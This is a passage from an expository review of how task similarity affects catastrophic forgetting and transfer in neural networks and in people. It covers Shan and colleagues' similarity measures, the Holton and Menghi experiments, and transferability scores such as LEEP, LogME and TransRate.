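| Hiratani | ρ_a: correlation between the matrices that turn hidden causes into inputs | ρ_b: correlation between the matrices that turn hidden causes into correct answers | The experimenter sets them |
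| Shan and colleagues | γ_feature: overlap of the feature subspaces. γ_RF: overlap along the features that the rules use | γ_rule: agreement of the rule vectors along shared features | A calculation from both data sets and a random network |

The biggest trap is to read γ_rule as an estimate of ρ_b. Overlap between the inputs doesn't affect ρ_b, whereas γ_rule counts agreement only along shared features. Applying Shan's definitions to Hiratani's model gives γ_RF = ρ_a²(1 + ρ_a²)/2 and γ_rule = ρ_a³ρ_b, and the law then reproduces Hiratani's formula for forgetting. Two of the task pairs from the previous section illustrate the difference:

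| ρ_a | ρ_b | γ_RF | γ_rule | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.154 | 0.74 |

The pair with the more similar readouts has a γ_rule one-seventh as large as the other pair's, because its features barely overlap. A low γ_rule therefore indicates forgetting only when γ_RF is much higher.

The definition of γ_rule also changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024) defined it as the plain cosine between the two rule vectors. For the smallest case with equal labels, that definition gives 0.5, while the later one gives 0.125. Values from the 2024 version therefore can't be used in the later law.

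### Targets and distractors

To vary the three measures independently, Shan and colleagues built tasks from 2,000 greyscale CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels. In each task, a tenth of the pictures were targets, labelled +1 or −1, and the rest were distractors, labelled 0. They controlled the fraction of all pictures that appeared in both tasks, the fraction of targets that appeared in both, and the fraction of shared targets whose labels were flipped.

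In a simplified case where the features of different pictures are all perpendicular, this design can separate the three similarity measures. γ_feature equals the fraction of all pictures that are shared, and γ_RF equals the fraction of targets that are shared. Flipping the labels of a fraction f of the shared targets multiplies γ_rule by 1 − 2f.

| What the tasks have in common | γ_feature | γ_RF | γ_rule | Forgetting |
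|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distractors, no targets | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All targets with the same labels, no distractors | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All targets with half the labels flipped, no distractors | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All pictures, half the targets' labels flipped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Distractors, like the front door's colour in the house-price example, can make two tasks look almost identical without affecting how much the network forgets.

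With the real images and ten hidden layers, forgetting closely followed 2(γ_RF − γ_rule) over the whole range from 0 to about 2 and didn't depend on γ_feature. Shan and colleagues also fitted a regression with all three measures, then left out one at a time. Leaving out γ_feature made almost no difference. They conclude that a measure of the inputs alone is unlikely to be very informative about forgetting.

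The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the 2025 supplement, the forgetting values came from the same simplified theory as the law, with fixed random features, and not from trained networks. The law adds only the symmetry assumption to that theory, so the fit mainly confirms that this assumption introduces little error here. A more demanding check used the full theory, in which hidden weights can change slightly. Conflict still predicted forgetting accurately, and γ_feature still didn't matter.

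The conclusion about γ_feature also depends partly on the experiment's design, which deliberately made overall overlap independent of relevant overlap. In the 2024 version, Shan and colleagues used random inputs labeled by teacher networks. Greater overlap between the tasks' inputs made forgetting worse and was the main influence on how fast forgetting built up over many tasks. This is probably because those tasks had no distractors, so more overall overlap also meant more relevant overlap. That would also explain why Hidekel and Raviv's label-free measure ranked the Split MNIST task pairs so well. Feature overlap can stand in for relevant-feature overlap in some families of tasks, but we can't tell which families from the measure alone.

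### Forgetting over long sequences

Two sequences of tasks can cause the same forgetting at first and very different amounts later. Shan and colleagues studied sequences in which every pair of tasks has the same relation, and tracked the error on the first task after t tasks. It rose quickly at first and then levelled off, close to the curve

forgetting after t tasks = F_max · (1 − e^(−(t−1)/τ))

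F_max is the level at which forgetting settles, and τ is the number of further tasks after which forgetting is about 63% of the way to that level.

Conflict determines how much the network forgets the first task after learning the second, but τ, the timescale of forgetting over longer sequences, depends mainly on the relevant-feature similarity γ_RF. Among sequences with little initial forgetting (below 0.05), τ was longest when γ_RF was near zero. It fell steeply as γ_RF began to rise, then more slowly. Forgetting therefore levels off within a few tasks when the tasks are similar, but keeps growing over more tasks when they are dissimilar.

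Suppose that two sequences each cause forgetting of 0.02 after the second task. With τ = 2, forgetting settles at about 0.05. With τ = 20, it settles at about 0.41, eight times as high. These values of τ are invented, but the pattern matches the two sequences that Shan and colleagues plot, where forgetting builds up for longer and settles at a higher level when the tasks are dissimilar.

A plausible explanation is that similar tasks partly repeat task 1, so each one pulls the shared part of the readout back towards values that also suit task 1, which limits the total drift. Dissimilar tasks each shift the readout slightly in a new direction, and later ones don't undo these shifts. A network can therefore learn two low-conflict tasks in sequence with little forgetting, but may forget much more over fifty tasks with equally low conflict.

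### Permuted and split benchmarks

Shan and colleagues then calculated the measures for standard benchmarks, using networks with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 hidden layers. For permuted tasks, they randomly divided the classes of an image data set into a +1 group and a −1 group, then shuffled some fraction of the pixels differently for each task. They took the images from data sets of handwritten digits, handwritten characters and clothing, and from CIFAR-100. In each split task, the network had to distinguish one handwritten character from another, or two CIFAR-100 classes from two others.

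Split tasks caused more forgetting than permuted ones, and shuffling more pixels increased forgetting. The two similarity measures account for both results. When only 5 to 15% of the pixels were shuffled, relevant-feature similarity (γ_RF) and rule similarity (γ_rule) were nearly equal, so they mostly cancelled and the tasks conflicted little. In split tasks, γ_rule was close to zero, so it cancelled almost none of γ_RF. Heavily permuted tasks behaved much like split ones.

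The near-zero γ_rule for split tasks probably results from averaging. Each value is a mean over 50 random draws of classes and examples. Swapping +1 and −1 in one task reverses the sign of γ_rule, so if the draws assign the labels at random, positive and negative values cancel out. Any single pair of split tasks may have a γ_rule well above or below zero. The experiments therefore show that the law describes types of task sequence on average, but not how well it ranks individual pairs, which matters when choosing between two particular tasks.

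The strength of the weight-change penalty mattered mostly for dissimilar tasks. With all the pixels in the digit images shuffled, a stronger penalty greatly reduced the error on the first task. The error was low at every penalty strength when only 5% of the pixels were shuffled, even if the learner kept none of its old weights, because a network that solves the second task also solves the first.

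### Depth lowers conflict, at least with random features

In every benchmark, deeper networks forgot less after one further task. The data were the same at each depth, so the difference must come from how the layers represent the data. For split tasks, γ_RF fell with depth while γ_rule stayed near zero, and for lightly permuted tasks both fell.

Raw feature overlap rises with depth, while the relevant overlap falls. By the formula for random ReLU layers, two images at right angles have features with a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Most of this increase is common to all pairs of images, so it can't help to separate the +1 images from the −1 images. The extra similarity between particular images shrinks with depth relative to the part of the features that is unique to each image. For a slight resemblance between otherwise unrelated images, this ratio is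 0.73 of its original value after one layer and 0.51 after three. This decrease is probably why the relevant overlap falls.

Depth is less helpful over long sequences. Because γ_RF is lower in a deep network, τ is longer and forgetting builds up over more tasks. In the lightly permuted sequences, this buildup nearly cancelled the initial benefit of depth, so the final level of forgetting changed much less with depth than the initial level did. The final level may have been lowest at an intermediate depth.

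Masip and colleagues found that depth is harmful in their toy model, where training changes the features. They measured each feature's capacity, which falls when its vector shrinks or begins to overlap with others. In deeper models, later tasks reduced this capacity drastically if the tasks shared features but used them differently, and somewhat less if the tasks used different features. The two results are compatible because Shan's simplified network doesn't learn features that later tasks could degrade. The benefit of depth may therefore not extend to networks that do learn their features.

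### From the law to trained networks

The symmetry assumption can fail badly. If b is twice as long as a in the smallest case, again with c = 0.5 and equal labels, the model trained on A outputs exactly 1 on b. This is correct, so learning B changes nothing and forgetting is zero. But the definitions in the table give γ_RF = 0.0625 and γ_rule = 0.156, so the law predicts forgetting of −0.19, which is impossible for a squared error. Shan and colleagues rescaled all images to the same length in their experiments, which rules out this problem. The exact expression ‖u − v‖² is safer for tasks that differ in brightness, difficulty or variety, and it requires the same dot products without assuming symmetry.

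The law also predicts squared error, which can be a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose all labels are +1 or −1 and forgetting is 0.25. Every output may have moved halfway to zero, which leaves every example correctly classified, or one output in sixteen may have flipped from one label to the other, which makes 6% of the answers wrong.

Measuring forgetting on training examples is a smaller concern. Shan and colleagues compared this measure with the rise in error on new images, using fully shuffled digits and networks with nine hidden layers. The two measures behaved similarly as the number of training examples grew.

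For the shared readout, evidence from networks trained by gradient descent is limited. The 2025 supplement tracks accuracy on the first of fifteen fully permuted digit tasks. The theory's accuracy was comparable to that of networks trained with a penalty on weight changes, or with a version of elastic weight consolidation that gives all earlier tasks equal importance. Networks trained without any penalty did worse. The law thus describes networks trained with such penalties reasonably well, but it probably underestimates forgetting under ordinary training. The experiment covers only one level of similarity, so it doesn't test whether conflict ranks trained networks correctly.

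The law also does not cover transfer. In these very wide networks with a shared readout, learning A first hardly affected how well the network did on new examples of B after it had learned B, so there was almost no transfer of this kind to predict.

*Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) cites the theory as an example of statistical physics that describes continual learning without giving a way to train networks. That is a fair description of the published work, although Shan and colleagues do suggest the direction of encouraging networks to learn reusable features, and so raising γ_rule.

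### Separate readouts and the load on the network

With a separate head for each task, a wide enough network doesn't have to forget anything, however much the tasks conflict, because it can leave its hidden weights alone and fit each task with a new head. Similarity starts to matter when the network is too narrow for this. Shan and colleagues measure narrowness by the load, α = m/N, the number of training examples per hidden unit. Their theory for this case covers two tasks and one hidden layer, with a very strong penalty on changes to the hidden weights.

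The network's behaviour changes abruptly at a load of α = 1 and at a critical load α_c that depends on the tasks.

| Regime | Load | Changes to hidden features | Forgetting of A | Error on new examples of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed representations | α < 1 | None | None | Finite, but grows without limit as α approaches 1 |
| Overfitting | 1 < α < α_c | Only changes that A's head ignores | None | Grows without limit as the penalty gets stronger |
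| Generalisation | α > α_c | Changes that also affect A's head | Some | Finite |

In the first regime, B's new head has more weights than B has examples, so it can fit every example without changes to the hidden weights. Above α = 1 it can't, so the hidden weights have to change.

The critical load depends on a fourth measure of similarity:

γ_sim = γ_feature + cos(V₁, V₂) − V₁ᵀP₂V₁ / ‖V₁‖²

α_c = γ_sim⁻²

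The last term in γ_sim is the fraction of the squared length of A's rule vector that lies in B's feature subspace. For identical tasks, γ_sim is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so α_c is also 1 and the overfitting regime disappears. For unrelated tasks, γ_sim is close to 0 and α_c is very large. If γ_sim is negative, the network overfits at every load above 1. γ_feature appears directly in this formula, unlike in the law for a shared readout.

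The printed formula has a problem when the tasks use opposite rules. If B has the same inputs as A but every label is reversed, γ_sim is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and Shan and colleagues conclude that the network always overfits above α = 1. But a network with separate heads can solve B by giving its new head the opposite sign, and nothing in training favours one sign over the other, so reversing every label should be no harder than repeating A. The derivation in the 2025 supplement squares the cosine, which correctly gives γ_sim = 1 for both identical and opposite rules. The two versions agree when the cosine is 0 or 1. The experiments wouldn't have exposed the problem, because they never flipped more than half the labels on average.

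### Perfect memory and failed learning

Shan and colleagues tested the predicted boundary on permuted and split digits. In the split version, both tasks required the same classification, such as telling 0s and 1s from 2s and 3s, but used the digits in different proportions. At a split ratio of 10%, the first task took 55% of its images from one pair of digits and 45% from the other, and the second task reversed these proportions. The final column below gives the predicted boundary as network sizes for 600 training examples.

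| Difference between the tasks | γ_sim | α_c | Hidden units at which B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of pixels shuffled | 0.81 | 1.51 | About 400 to 600 |
| 15% of pixels shuffled | 0.56 | 3.19 | About 190 to 600 |
| Split ratio of 10% | 0.81 | 1.54 | About 390 to 600 |
| Split ratio of 25% | 0.57 | 3.03 | About 200 to 600 |

The predicted boundary matched the load at which forgetting appeared and the error on new examples of B became finite. This part of the theory also has better support from trained networks. With 600 examples, one hidden layer and a penalty on weight changes, gradient descent produced the same three regimes, with the boundary where the formula predicts. With two hidden layers, the overfitting regime was slightly larger than the one-layer formula predicts.

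With a strong penalty, a network can remember A perfectly and fit every training example of B, yet still fail on new examples of B. The network has to change its hidden features to fit B, and the penalty keeps those changes as small as possible. In the overfitting regime, the changes lie in directions that have zero weight in A's head, so the network's answers on A stay the same. The changes are also tiny, so B's head needs huge weights to turn them into outputs of +1 and −1. According to the theory, the average squared weight in B's head grows with the square root of the penalty. These weights amplify any small difference between a new image and the training images, so the output on the new image can be almost anything. Shan and colleagues call this catastrophic anterograde interference, where "anterograde" refers to the effect of old learning on new learning.

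The hidden layer shows the same failure. When a network has learned a two-class task well, images from the same class usually have similar features. After training on both tasks, the learned part of the features grouped task A's images by class but not task B's. The changes made while training on B didn't depend on B's labels, so the network had memorised B's examples without learning anything about B's classes.

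More similar tasks avoid this outcome but cause some forgetting. When γ_sim is high enough for the load, the hidden features change in ways that reflect both tasks' labels, and the network loses some accuracy on A but learns to handle new examples of B. A score that measured only forgetting would therefore rank the dissimilar pair as better to learn in sequence, even though the network learned nothing useful about that pair's second task.

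At a load of 3, with completely shuffled digits or completely separate classes, weakening the penalty to an intermediate strength kept the error on new examples of both tasks close to that of a network trained on only one of them. The features then grouped both tasks' images by class. Training on a mixture of A and B before moving on to B also shrank the overfitting regime, and using several mixtures with gradually more of B shrank it further. However, this method can't be used if A's examples are no longer available.

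Separate heads can be a disadvantage. Shan and colleagues compared single-head and multi-head networks on digit tasks that shared no classes. The multi-head network always did better on A. But as the load rose, its error on new examples of B grew well above that of a network trained only on B, while the single-head network's error stayed close to that level. At loads above 1, the single-head network could do better overall when each network was judged by its worse task.

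## Rule similarity in people and networks given the same tasks

Psychologists asked whether similar tasks interfere more with each other long before anyone trained a neural network. In 1920, Robinson had people study four-digit numbers for three minutes, spend three more minutes on a second activity, and then recall the numbers. According to MacLeod's *Interference theory*, a history of the field, recall was considerably worse only when the second activity was studying more four-digit numbers. Multiplying numbers or learning poetry did much less harm.

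But studying the same numbers again must help, since people learn by repetition. The Skaggs-Robinson hypothesis, from the 1920s, uses one curve to describe both this benefit and the interference between similar tasks. According to Loterre's dictionary entry *Skaggs-Robinson hypothesis*, people retain the first task best when the tasks are nearly identical, worst when they are moderately similar, and somewhat better again when they are different. The same curve later appeared in image networks and teacher-student models.

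In 1949, Osgood objected that the hypothesis left open how similar "moderately similar" was, so almost any result could fit it. It also left open whether the stimuli or the responses had to be similar. He separated the two and summarised the experiments on lists of paired items in three laws:

- If the stimuli change but the responses stay the same, each list helps the other, and more so when the stimuli are alike.
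- If the stimuli stay the same but the responses change, the lists interfere, though less when the responses are alike.
- If both change, the lists interfere, and more so when the stimuli are alike.

These laws determine the shape of Osgood's surface, his three-dimensional graph of transfer and interference. Hiratani's formula for transfer, ρ_a(2ρ_b − ρ_a), has much the same shape if ρ_a stands for the similarity of the stimuli and ρ_b for the similarity of the responses. It is zero when the stimuli are unrelated, rises with ρ_a when the responses are identical, and falls with ρ_a when the responses are unrelated. Osgood had little evidence for one edge of his surface, where he assumed that directly opposed responses would interfere most.

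### Learning one rule after another

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained both people and networks on task A, then on task B, and then retested them on A. In a task, each of six fictional plants has one location on a ring in summer and another in winter. The learner places a plant on the ring for summer, sees the correct location, and then places it for winter. The summer locations are arbitrary, so people have to memorise them. The task's rule is the angle from a plant's summer location to its winter one, such as 120° clockwise, which is the same for every plant.

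Task B used six new plants, and nobody told the participants that a new task had begun. If rule A was 120°, rule B was also 120° in the Same condition, 90° or 150° in the Near condition, and 300° in the Far condition. Each phase had 120 trials, enough to show each plant ten times in each season. During the retest, learners got feedback only on summer locations, so their winter answers showed which rule they were using.

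Holton and colleagues recruited 417 people online and excluded 112 who had used aids such as pen and paper or hadn't learned task A. That left 103 people in the Same condition and 101 in each of the other two conditions. Each person had a matching network, which received the same sequence of trials, repeated 100 times per phase. The networks were linear, with one input per plant, 50 hidden units, and one set of outputs for both tasks.

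Accuracy was 1 minus (error divided by 180°), so guessing would average 0.5. Holton and colleagues measured transfer as the change in winter accuracy from the last round of A to the first round of B. They measured interference as the share of winter answers that followed rule B instead of rule A in the retest. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Difference between conditions | People | Networks |
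|---|---|---|
| Transfer, Same minus Far | 0.19 to 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Transfer, Near minus Far | 0.13 to 0.23 | 0.80 to 0.81 |
| Interference, Near minus Far | 0.08 to 0.31 | About 1 |

The Near and Far conditions differed in the same direction for people and networks, but the effects were much larger in the networks. At the switch, networks in the Near condition lost 0.17 in accuracy, the same as a perfect learner would lose by still using the old rule, which was now off by 30°. Networks in the Far condition lost nearly 1, so they placed the new plants almost directly opposite the correct location, which is much worse than guessing. People in the Far condition scattered their answers widely instead.

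In the retest, Near networks applied rule B to all of A's plants, while Far networks went back to rule A. Holton and colleagues call the Near result truly catastrophic forgetting, but "interference" here means losing the rule, and the Near networks lost little accuracy. A learner who switches completely to a rule 30° away loses only 0.17 in accuracy, as much as a Far learner would lose by using rule B on one trial in six.

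The difference in people also depends on which participants are included. As planned, Holton and colleagues excluded 28 people who were still using rule A during task B. The group sizes show that 21 were in the Near condition and only 7 in the Far condition. Excluding them makes sense for testing whether new learning damages old learning, because they hadn't learned the new rule, but including them would probably have narrowed the gap between the conditions.

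### Shared and separate subspaces

A network with a single layer of weights could not have transferred anything, because each plant has its own input and so its own weights. In a two-layer network, the plants share the readout. After task A, any pattern of hidden activity that produces a summer location also produces a winter location 120° further round. Learning a new plant's summer location then gives that plant a hidden pattern, which the readout also turns into a winter location that follows rule A.

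The shared readout also explains the interference. In the Near condition, after training on B, the hidden activity for A's plants and B's plants lay in the same plane (a principal angle of 0°), so adjusting the readout to fit rule B also changed the winter answers for A's plants. In the Far condition, the two planes were at 90° and the hidden activity had twice as many dimensions. Learning B also began with a plateau there, as learning A had, probably because the network was building a new subspace. Lee and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in their account of reused hidden units.

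Holton and colleagues call the Far rules both "opposite" and "orthogonal", and a short calculation shows why both words fit. The network has to produce four numbers for each plant, two coordinates for summer and two for winter. If the summer location is at angle s and the rule is r, they are

(cos s, sin s, cos(s + r), sin(s + r))

For a fixed rule, these lists all lie in one plane, whatever the plant. If two rules differ by an angle d, both principal angles between their planes are d/2, which is 0° for Same, 15° for Near and 90° for Far. In the Far condition, the winter halves of the lists point in opposite directions but the summer halves agree, so their contributions to the dot product cancel and the full lists are perpendicular. No two rules in this design can be more than 90° apart by this measure.

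### Why the opposite rule did so little harm

These results are consistent with the finding that tasks interfere most when they share features but need opposed rules, mainly because task B used new plants. In Hiratani's and Shan's models, the inputs and fixed features determine how much two tasks overlap. In Holton's networks, the inputs didn't overlap, and any overlap in the hidden layer came from training. Near tasks ended up with shared features and different rules, which is the harmful combination, whereas far tasks ended up with separate features, so their rules didn't conflict.

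Reusing A's plants should reverse the order. Suppose that B kept the plants and their summer locations and moved only the winter locations, by an angle d. A network that gives one winter answer per plant would have to replace every old answer. On a ring of radius 1, its squared error on A's winter locations would be

2(1 − cos d)

This is 0.27 for a shift of 30° and 4 for a shift of 180°, so the Far rule would do about fifteen times as much damage as the Near one. Shan's law for forgetting gives the same expression when relevant-feature similarity is 1 and rule similarity is cos d. Holton and colleagues didn't run this version, so we don't know whether people would show the same reversal.

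The word "dissimilar" therefore covers very different cases:

| Study | Inputs in task B | A "dissimilar" task B | Forgetting of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holton and colleagues, networks | New plants | Winter rule shifted by 180° | None |
| Lee and colleagues (2022) | Same distribution, new head | Perpendicular hidden weights | Little |
| Hiratani | Same inputs | Unrelated answers | 2, where 1 is the error before training |
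| Shan and colleagues | Same pictures | Half of the targets' labels flipped | 2, where 1 is the error of an output of zero |

Holton's result also shows a limit of measures computed from data and a random network. In a very wide linear network with random weights, the plants of the two tasks would have almost perpendicular features, so γ_rule and γ_RF would both be near zero in all three conditions. Both measures would predict almost no forgetting, even though rule A was completely lost in the Near condition. When a network learns its own features, the similarity of the rules can determine how much the features overlap, so an experimenter can no longer vary the two kinds of similarity independently.

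### Lumpers and splitters

The average for the Near condition combines two groups of people. Some returned to rule A in the retest and others used rule B, with few in between. Holton and colleagues call the 42 people whose answers fitted rule A better "splitters" and the 38 whose answers fitted rule B better "lumpers", after Darwin's terms for naturalists who divide species finely or group them together.

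They reproduced the two groups by changing the size of the networks' initial weights. With tiny weights between the inputs and the hidden layer, training is rich, and the plants' hidden patterns come to reflect the rule. With large random weights, training is lazy, and each plant's hidden pattern starts out strong and nearly perpendicular to the others, then changes little.

| Measure | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
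|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy at the switch to B | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Winter accuracy on a plant without winter feedback | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Summer accuracy in task A | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Share of plants assigned to the correct half of the study | 90% | 76% | – | – |
| Interference in the retest | Low | High | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Angle between the two tasks' hidden subspaces | – | – | 75° | 0.5° |

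Lumpers did better than splitters wherever the rule could help, including on one plant in task A whose winter location they never saw, but they were worse at memorising individual summer locations. Greater effort alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. Splitters seem to have relied more on memory. Holton and colleagues also simulated replay, separate modules and elastic weight consolidation, but lazy networks matched the splitters best because they also generalised poorly within a task.

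Before task B began, the people who later lost rule A already differed from those who kept it on two of these measures: accuracy on the plant without winter feedback and accuracy on summer locations. These are differences between group averages, and Holton and colleagues didn't test how well they predict what a new individual will do. Still, they suggest that how someone learns the first task is related to how much of it a second task will make them forget, even when the rules are equally similar for everyone.

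The link to rich and lazy training is more speculative, because the brain has no obvious counterpart to the size of initial weights and the study recorded no brain activity. It is also unclear whether the same people would be lumpers in a different task. Telling the groups apart takes some care, because the rules were only 30° apart and the Near group's average winter error at the end of task B was still about 23°. But the two clear clusters make it unlikely that noise alone produced the groups.

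### When feature learning helps

Graldi and colleagues studied networks between the lazy and rich extremes. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10, split into successive tasks, and varied the scaling factor that controls feature learning. Forgetting stayed low until the factor reached a threshold, then rose sharply. The features likewise barely changed below the threshold and changed a lot above it. Some feature learning made each new task easier to learn, so final accuracy was highest at a factor of about 0.1, regardless of network width. Widening the network reduced forgetting only below the threshold.

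The threshold depended on how similar the tasks were. In a second experiment, with handwritten digits, Graldi and colleagues varied how much of each image they shuffled. When tasks were more alike, features changed less at every setting, forgetting began to rise sharply at a higher factor, and the best factor was closer to 1. One sentence in the paper's introduction says the threshold moves in the opposite direction, but the results and graphs both show it rising with similarity.

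This looks like the reverse of Holton's finding that rich networks forgot when the changed rule was most similar to the original (the Near condition), but the two studies changed different things. Shuffled digits keep their labels, so features that suit one task also suit a similar one. In the Near condition, the old features were just as reusable, but the rule had changed. Rich training is therefore safe for similar tasks only if their answers are compatible.

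A third experiment used TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, and varied the number of classes in each task. With forty classes per task, forgetting first rose and then fell as feature learning increased. Graldi and colleagues call this the pretraining effect, in which the first task produces features general enough for later tasks to use without changing them much. They treat tasks with more classes as more similar, because broader tasks overlap more. But a network also learns more from a broader first task, which could protect its features even if the tasks were no more alike.

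For two tasks, Graldi and colleagues also derive an equation for forgetting that holds at any level of feature learning:

rate of forgetting = − Σ (error on a) × K(a, b) × (error on b)

The sum runs over all pairs of inputs from A and B, and K is the neural tangent kernel between them. Just after the switch, the errors on A are close to zero, so forgetting starts slowly even when the overlap is large. Because K changes during rich training, measuring it once at the switch isn't enough to predict forgetting.

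### Learning both tasks together

Similar structure can also make two tasks harder to learn when people practise them together. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether a seed would grow or die. For one kind of seed, the answer depended on the amounts of sun and water, shown by the opacity of two symbols. For the other, it depended on the seed's horizontal and vertical position. Trials of the two tasks were mixed together, and every trial showed both displays, with the kind of seed indicating which one mattered.

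The same pattern linked the two features to the answer in both tasks for half of the 54 people analysed, while the other half had perpendicular patterns. Menghi and colleagues expected the same-pattern group to learn faster, but it reached 60% accuracy during training, compared with 67% for the other group. In a later test without feedback, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and the groups did equally well on new combinations of features.

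Recordings of the magnetic fields produced by brain activity suggest why. During training, brain activity for corresponding stimuli in the two tasks was similar in the group with matching patterns and dissimilar in the other group. By the test, it was dissimilar in both groups. People with matching tasks may have confused the two at first and then learned to keep them apart, although some of the comparisons supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

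Menghi and colleagues then trained networks on simplified versions of the tasks and varied how much the two tasks' input features overlapped:

| Overlap between input features | Which pair the network learned faster |
|---|---|
| None | No difference |
| Partial | Different patterns |
| Complete | Same pattern, by a wide margin |

When overlap is complete, the network can treat matching tasks as one and ignore the cue, but when overlap is partial it has to separate them, which takes longer if the patterns match. In Hiratani's model, a higher readout correlation never hurts performance, but that model receives only one task's input at a time, so it never has to ignore a competing display.

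The experiment measures interference during learning, not forgetting after a switch, so it doesn't contradict Holton's finding that similar rules transfer better. Menghi and colleagues suggest that the schedule explains the difference, since Holton's participants finished one task before starting the next. Holton's participants also had no cue to follow and no second display to ignore, and either difference could matter. Menghi, Viganò and colleagues (2025) compared the two schedules directly in *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*. As before, mixing the tasks hurt performance when their structures were similar, which they contrast with the effect of learning the tasks in separate blocks.

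## Scores that predict transfer before training

Most of the measures so far come from research on interference, but transferability scores come from the more practical problem of choosing a pretrained model. Anyone building an image classifier can start from thousands of pretrained models, and fine-tuning each one on the new task to find the best would take too much computation. Transferability scores are quick to compute, so you can score every model and fine-tune only the most promising. The pretrained model has learned task A, and the new task is B.

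These scores predict accuracy on B after transfer, not the improvement over a network that never learned A. If B and the architecture are the same for every candidate, accuracy and improvement give the same ranking, because the from-scratch baseline is also the same. If B varies, a score can appear to predict transfer well just because it correlates with how easy each task is.

### Comparing labels: NCE and LEEP

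Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, predict transfer from task A to task B using only their labels. They assume that both tasks label the same images, and count how often each label from A occurs with each label from B. From these counts they compute the conditional entropy H(Y|Z), the average uncertainty about B's label Y given A's label Z. Their score, negative conditional entropy (NCE), is −H(Y|Z), so the best possible value is 0.

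Suppose that task A is naming a handwritten digit and task B is sorting digits into odd and even. The digit determines whether it is odd or even, so the negative conditional entropy (NCE) from A to B is 0. From B to A, knowing whether a digit is odd or even leaves five equally likely digits, so NCE is −ln 5, or about −1.61.

Tran and colleagues prove a guarantee for networks that keep A's features and get a new readout for B. The average log-probability of the correct label on B is at least the average on A minus H(Y|Z). The network may do much better than this minimum. If A is to classify digits as odd or even and B is to classify them as small or large, NCE is −0.67, hardly better than the −0.69 for unrelated labels. But a network trained on A may have features that identify each digit, and those features would work well for B.

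Two data sets rarely label the same images. LEEP, short for log expected empirical prediction, gets around this by using the pretrained model's predictions in place of A's labels. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, compute it in three steps:

1. Run the model on B's n examples. For each example x, this gives θ(x)_z, the probability of each of A's classes z.
2. Estimate how B's labels go with A's classes. P(y|z) is the sum of θ(x)_z over the examples with label y, divided by its sum over all examples.
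3. Use these to predict B's labels, and average the log-probability of the correct ones:

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ ln [ Σ_z P(yᵢ|z) · θ(xᵢ)_z ]

For example, suppose a model has learned to tell cats from cars, and B consists of two photographs of dogs and two of trucks.

| Photograph | Model's probability of "cat" | Model's probability of "car" | Resulting probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
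| Dog 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Dog 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Truck 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Truck 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The "cat" column adds up to 2.0, and dogs contribute 1.6 of that, so P(dog|cat) = 0.8. Similarly, P(dog|car) = 0.4/2.0 = 0.2. The probability of "dog" for the first photograph is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The average logarithm of the last column is −0.39. A model that gave each class a probability of 0.5 for every photograph would score −0.69.

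If you instead label each photograph with the model's most likely class, every dog is labeled a cat and every truck a car, and NCE is 0, the best possible score. LEEP is lower because it accounts for the model's uncertainty. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues state that LEEP can't fall below NCE plus the average log-probability of those most likely classes. That limit would be −0.23 here, but LEEP is below it, which contradicts their claim. The inequality holds if NCE uses the P(y|z) from step 2 instead of counts.

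A variant called N-LEEP replaces A's classes with clusters found in the model's features, so it also works for models without a classification layer.

### Comparing features with B's labels: H-score, LogME and TransRate

The next three scores use the features that the pretrained model computes for B's examples, together with B's labels. None of them needs A's data. The H-score measures how well the features separate B's classes:

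H = Tr[ cov(f)⁻¹ · cov(E[f|y]) ]

Here f is the feature vector, cov(f) describes how the features vary over all examples, and cov(E[f|y]) describes how the class averages vary. With a single feature, H is the share of the feature's variance that the classes account for. If the class averages are +1 and −1 and the variance within each class is 1, the total variance is 2 and H is 0.5. If the variance within each class were 0, H would be 1.

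*PACTran* (2022) points out that the H-score is optimal for least-squares error, which classifiers rarely use. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a version that ranges from 0 to 1, calculated by dividing the H-score by that of the best possible features for B. Finding those features would require solving B first.

Small data sets cause a bigger problem, because a linear readout with more features than examples can usually fit any labels perfectly, so the score doesn't separate good features from bad. A later version regularises the covariance matrix to make the score more stable, as Fouquet, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2023) explain in *Transferability Metrics for Object Detection*.

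LogME, short for logarithm of maximum evidence, imagines a linear readout with random weights w:

LogME = max over α, β of ln ∫ p(w|α) · p(y|F, w, β) dw

F contains the features of B's examples, α sets how small the weights are likely to be, and β sets how precisely the readout should match the labels y. The integral averages over all possible readouts instead of taking the best one, so features score higher when many readouts of moderate size fit the labels than when only a few finely tuned ones do. For tasks with several classes, LogME treats each class as a separate yes/no target and averages the results.

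TransRate estimates how much information the features carry about B's labels. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, use a quantity R, the coding rate, which estimates how much information you need to store a set of features to within a small error ε:

R(Z) = ½ ln det( I + ZZᵀ / (nε) )

TransRate = R(all examples) − Σ_c (n_c/n) · R(examples in class c)

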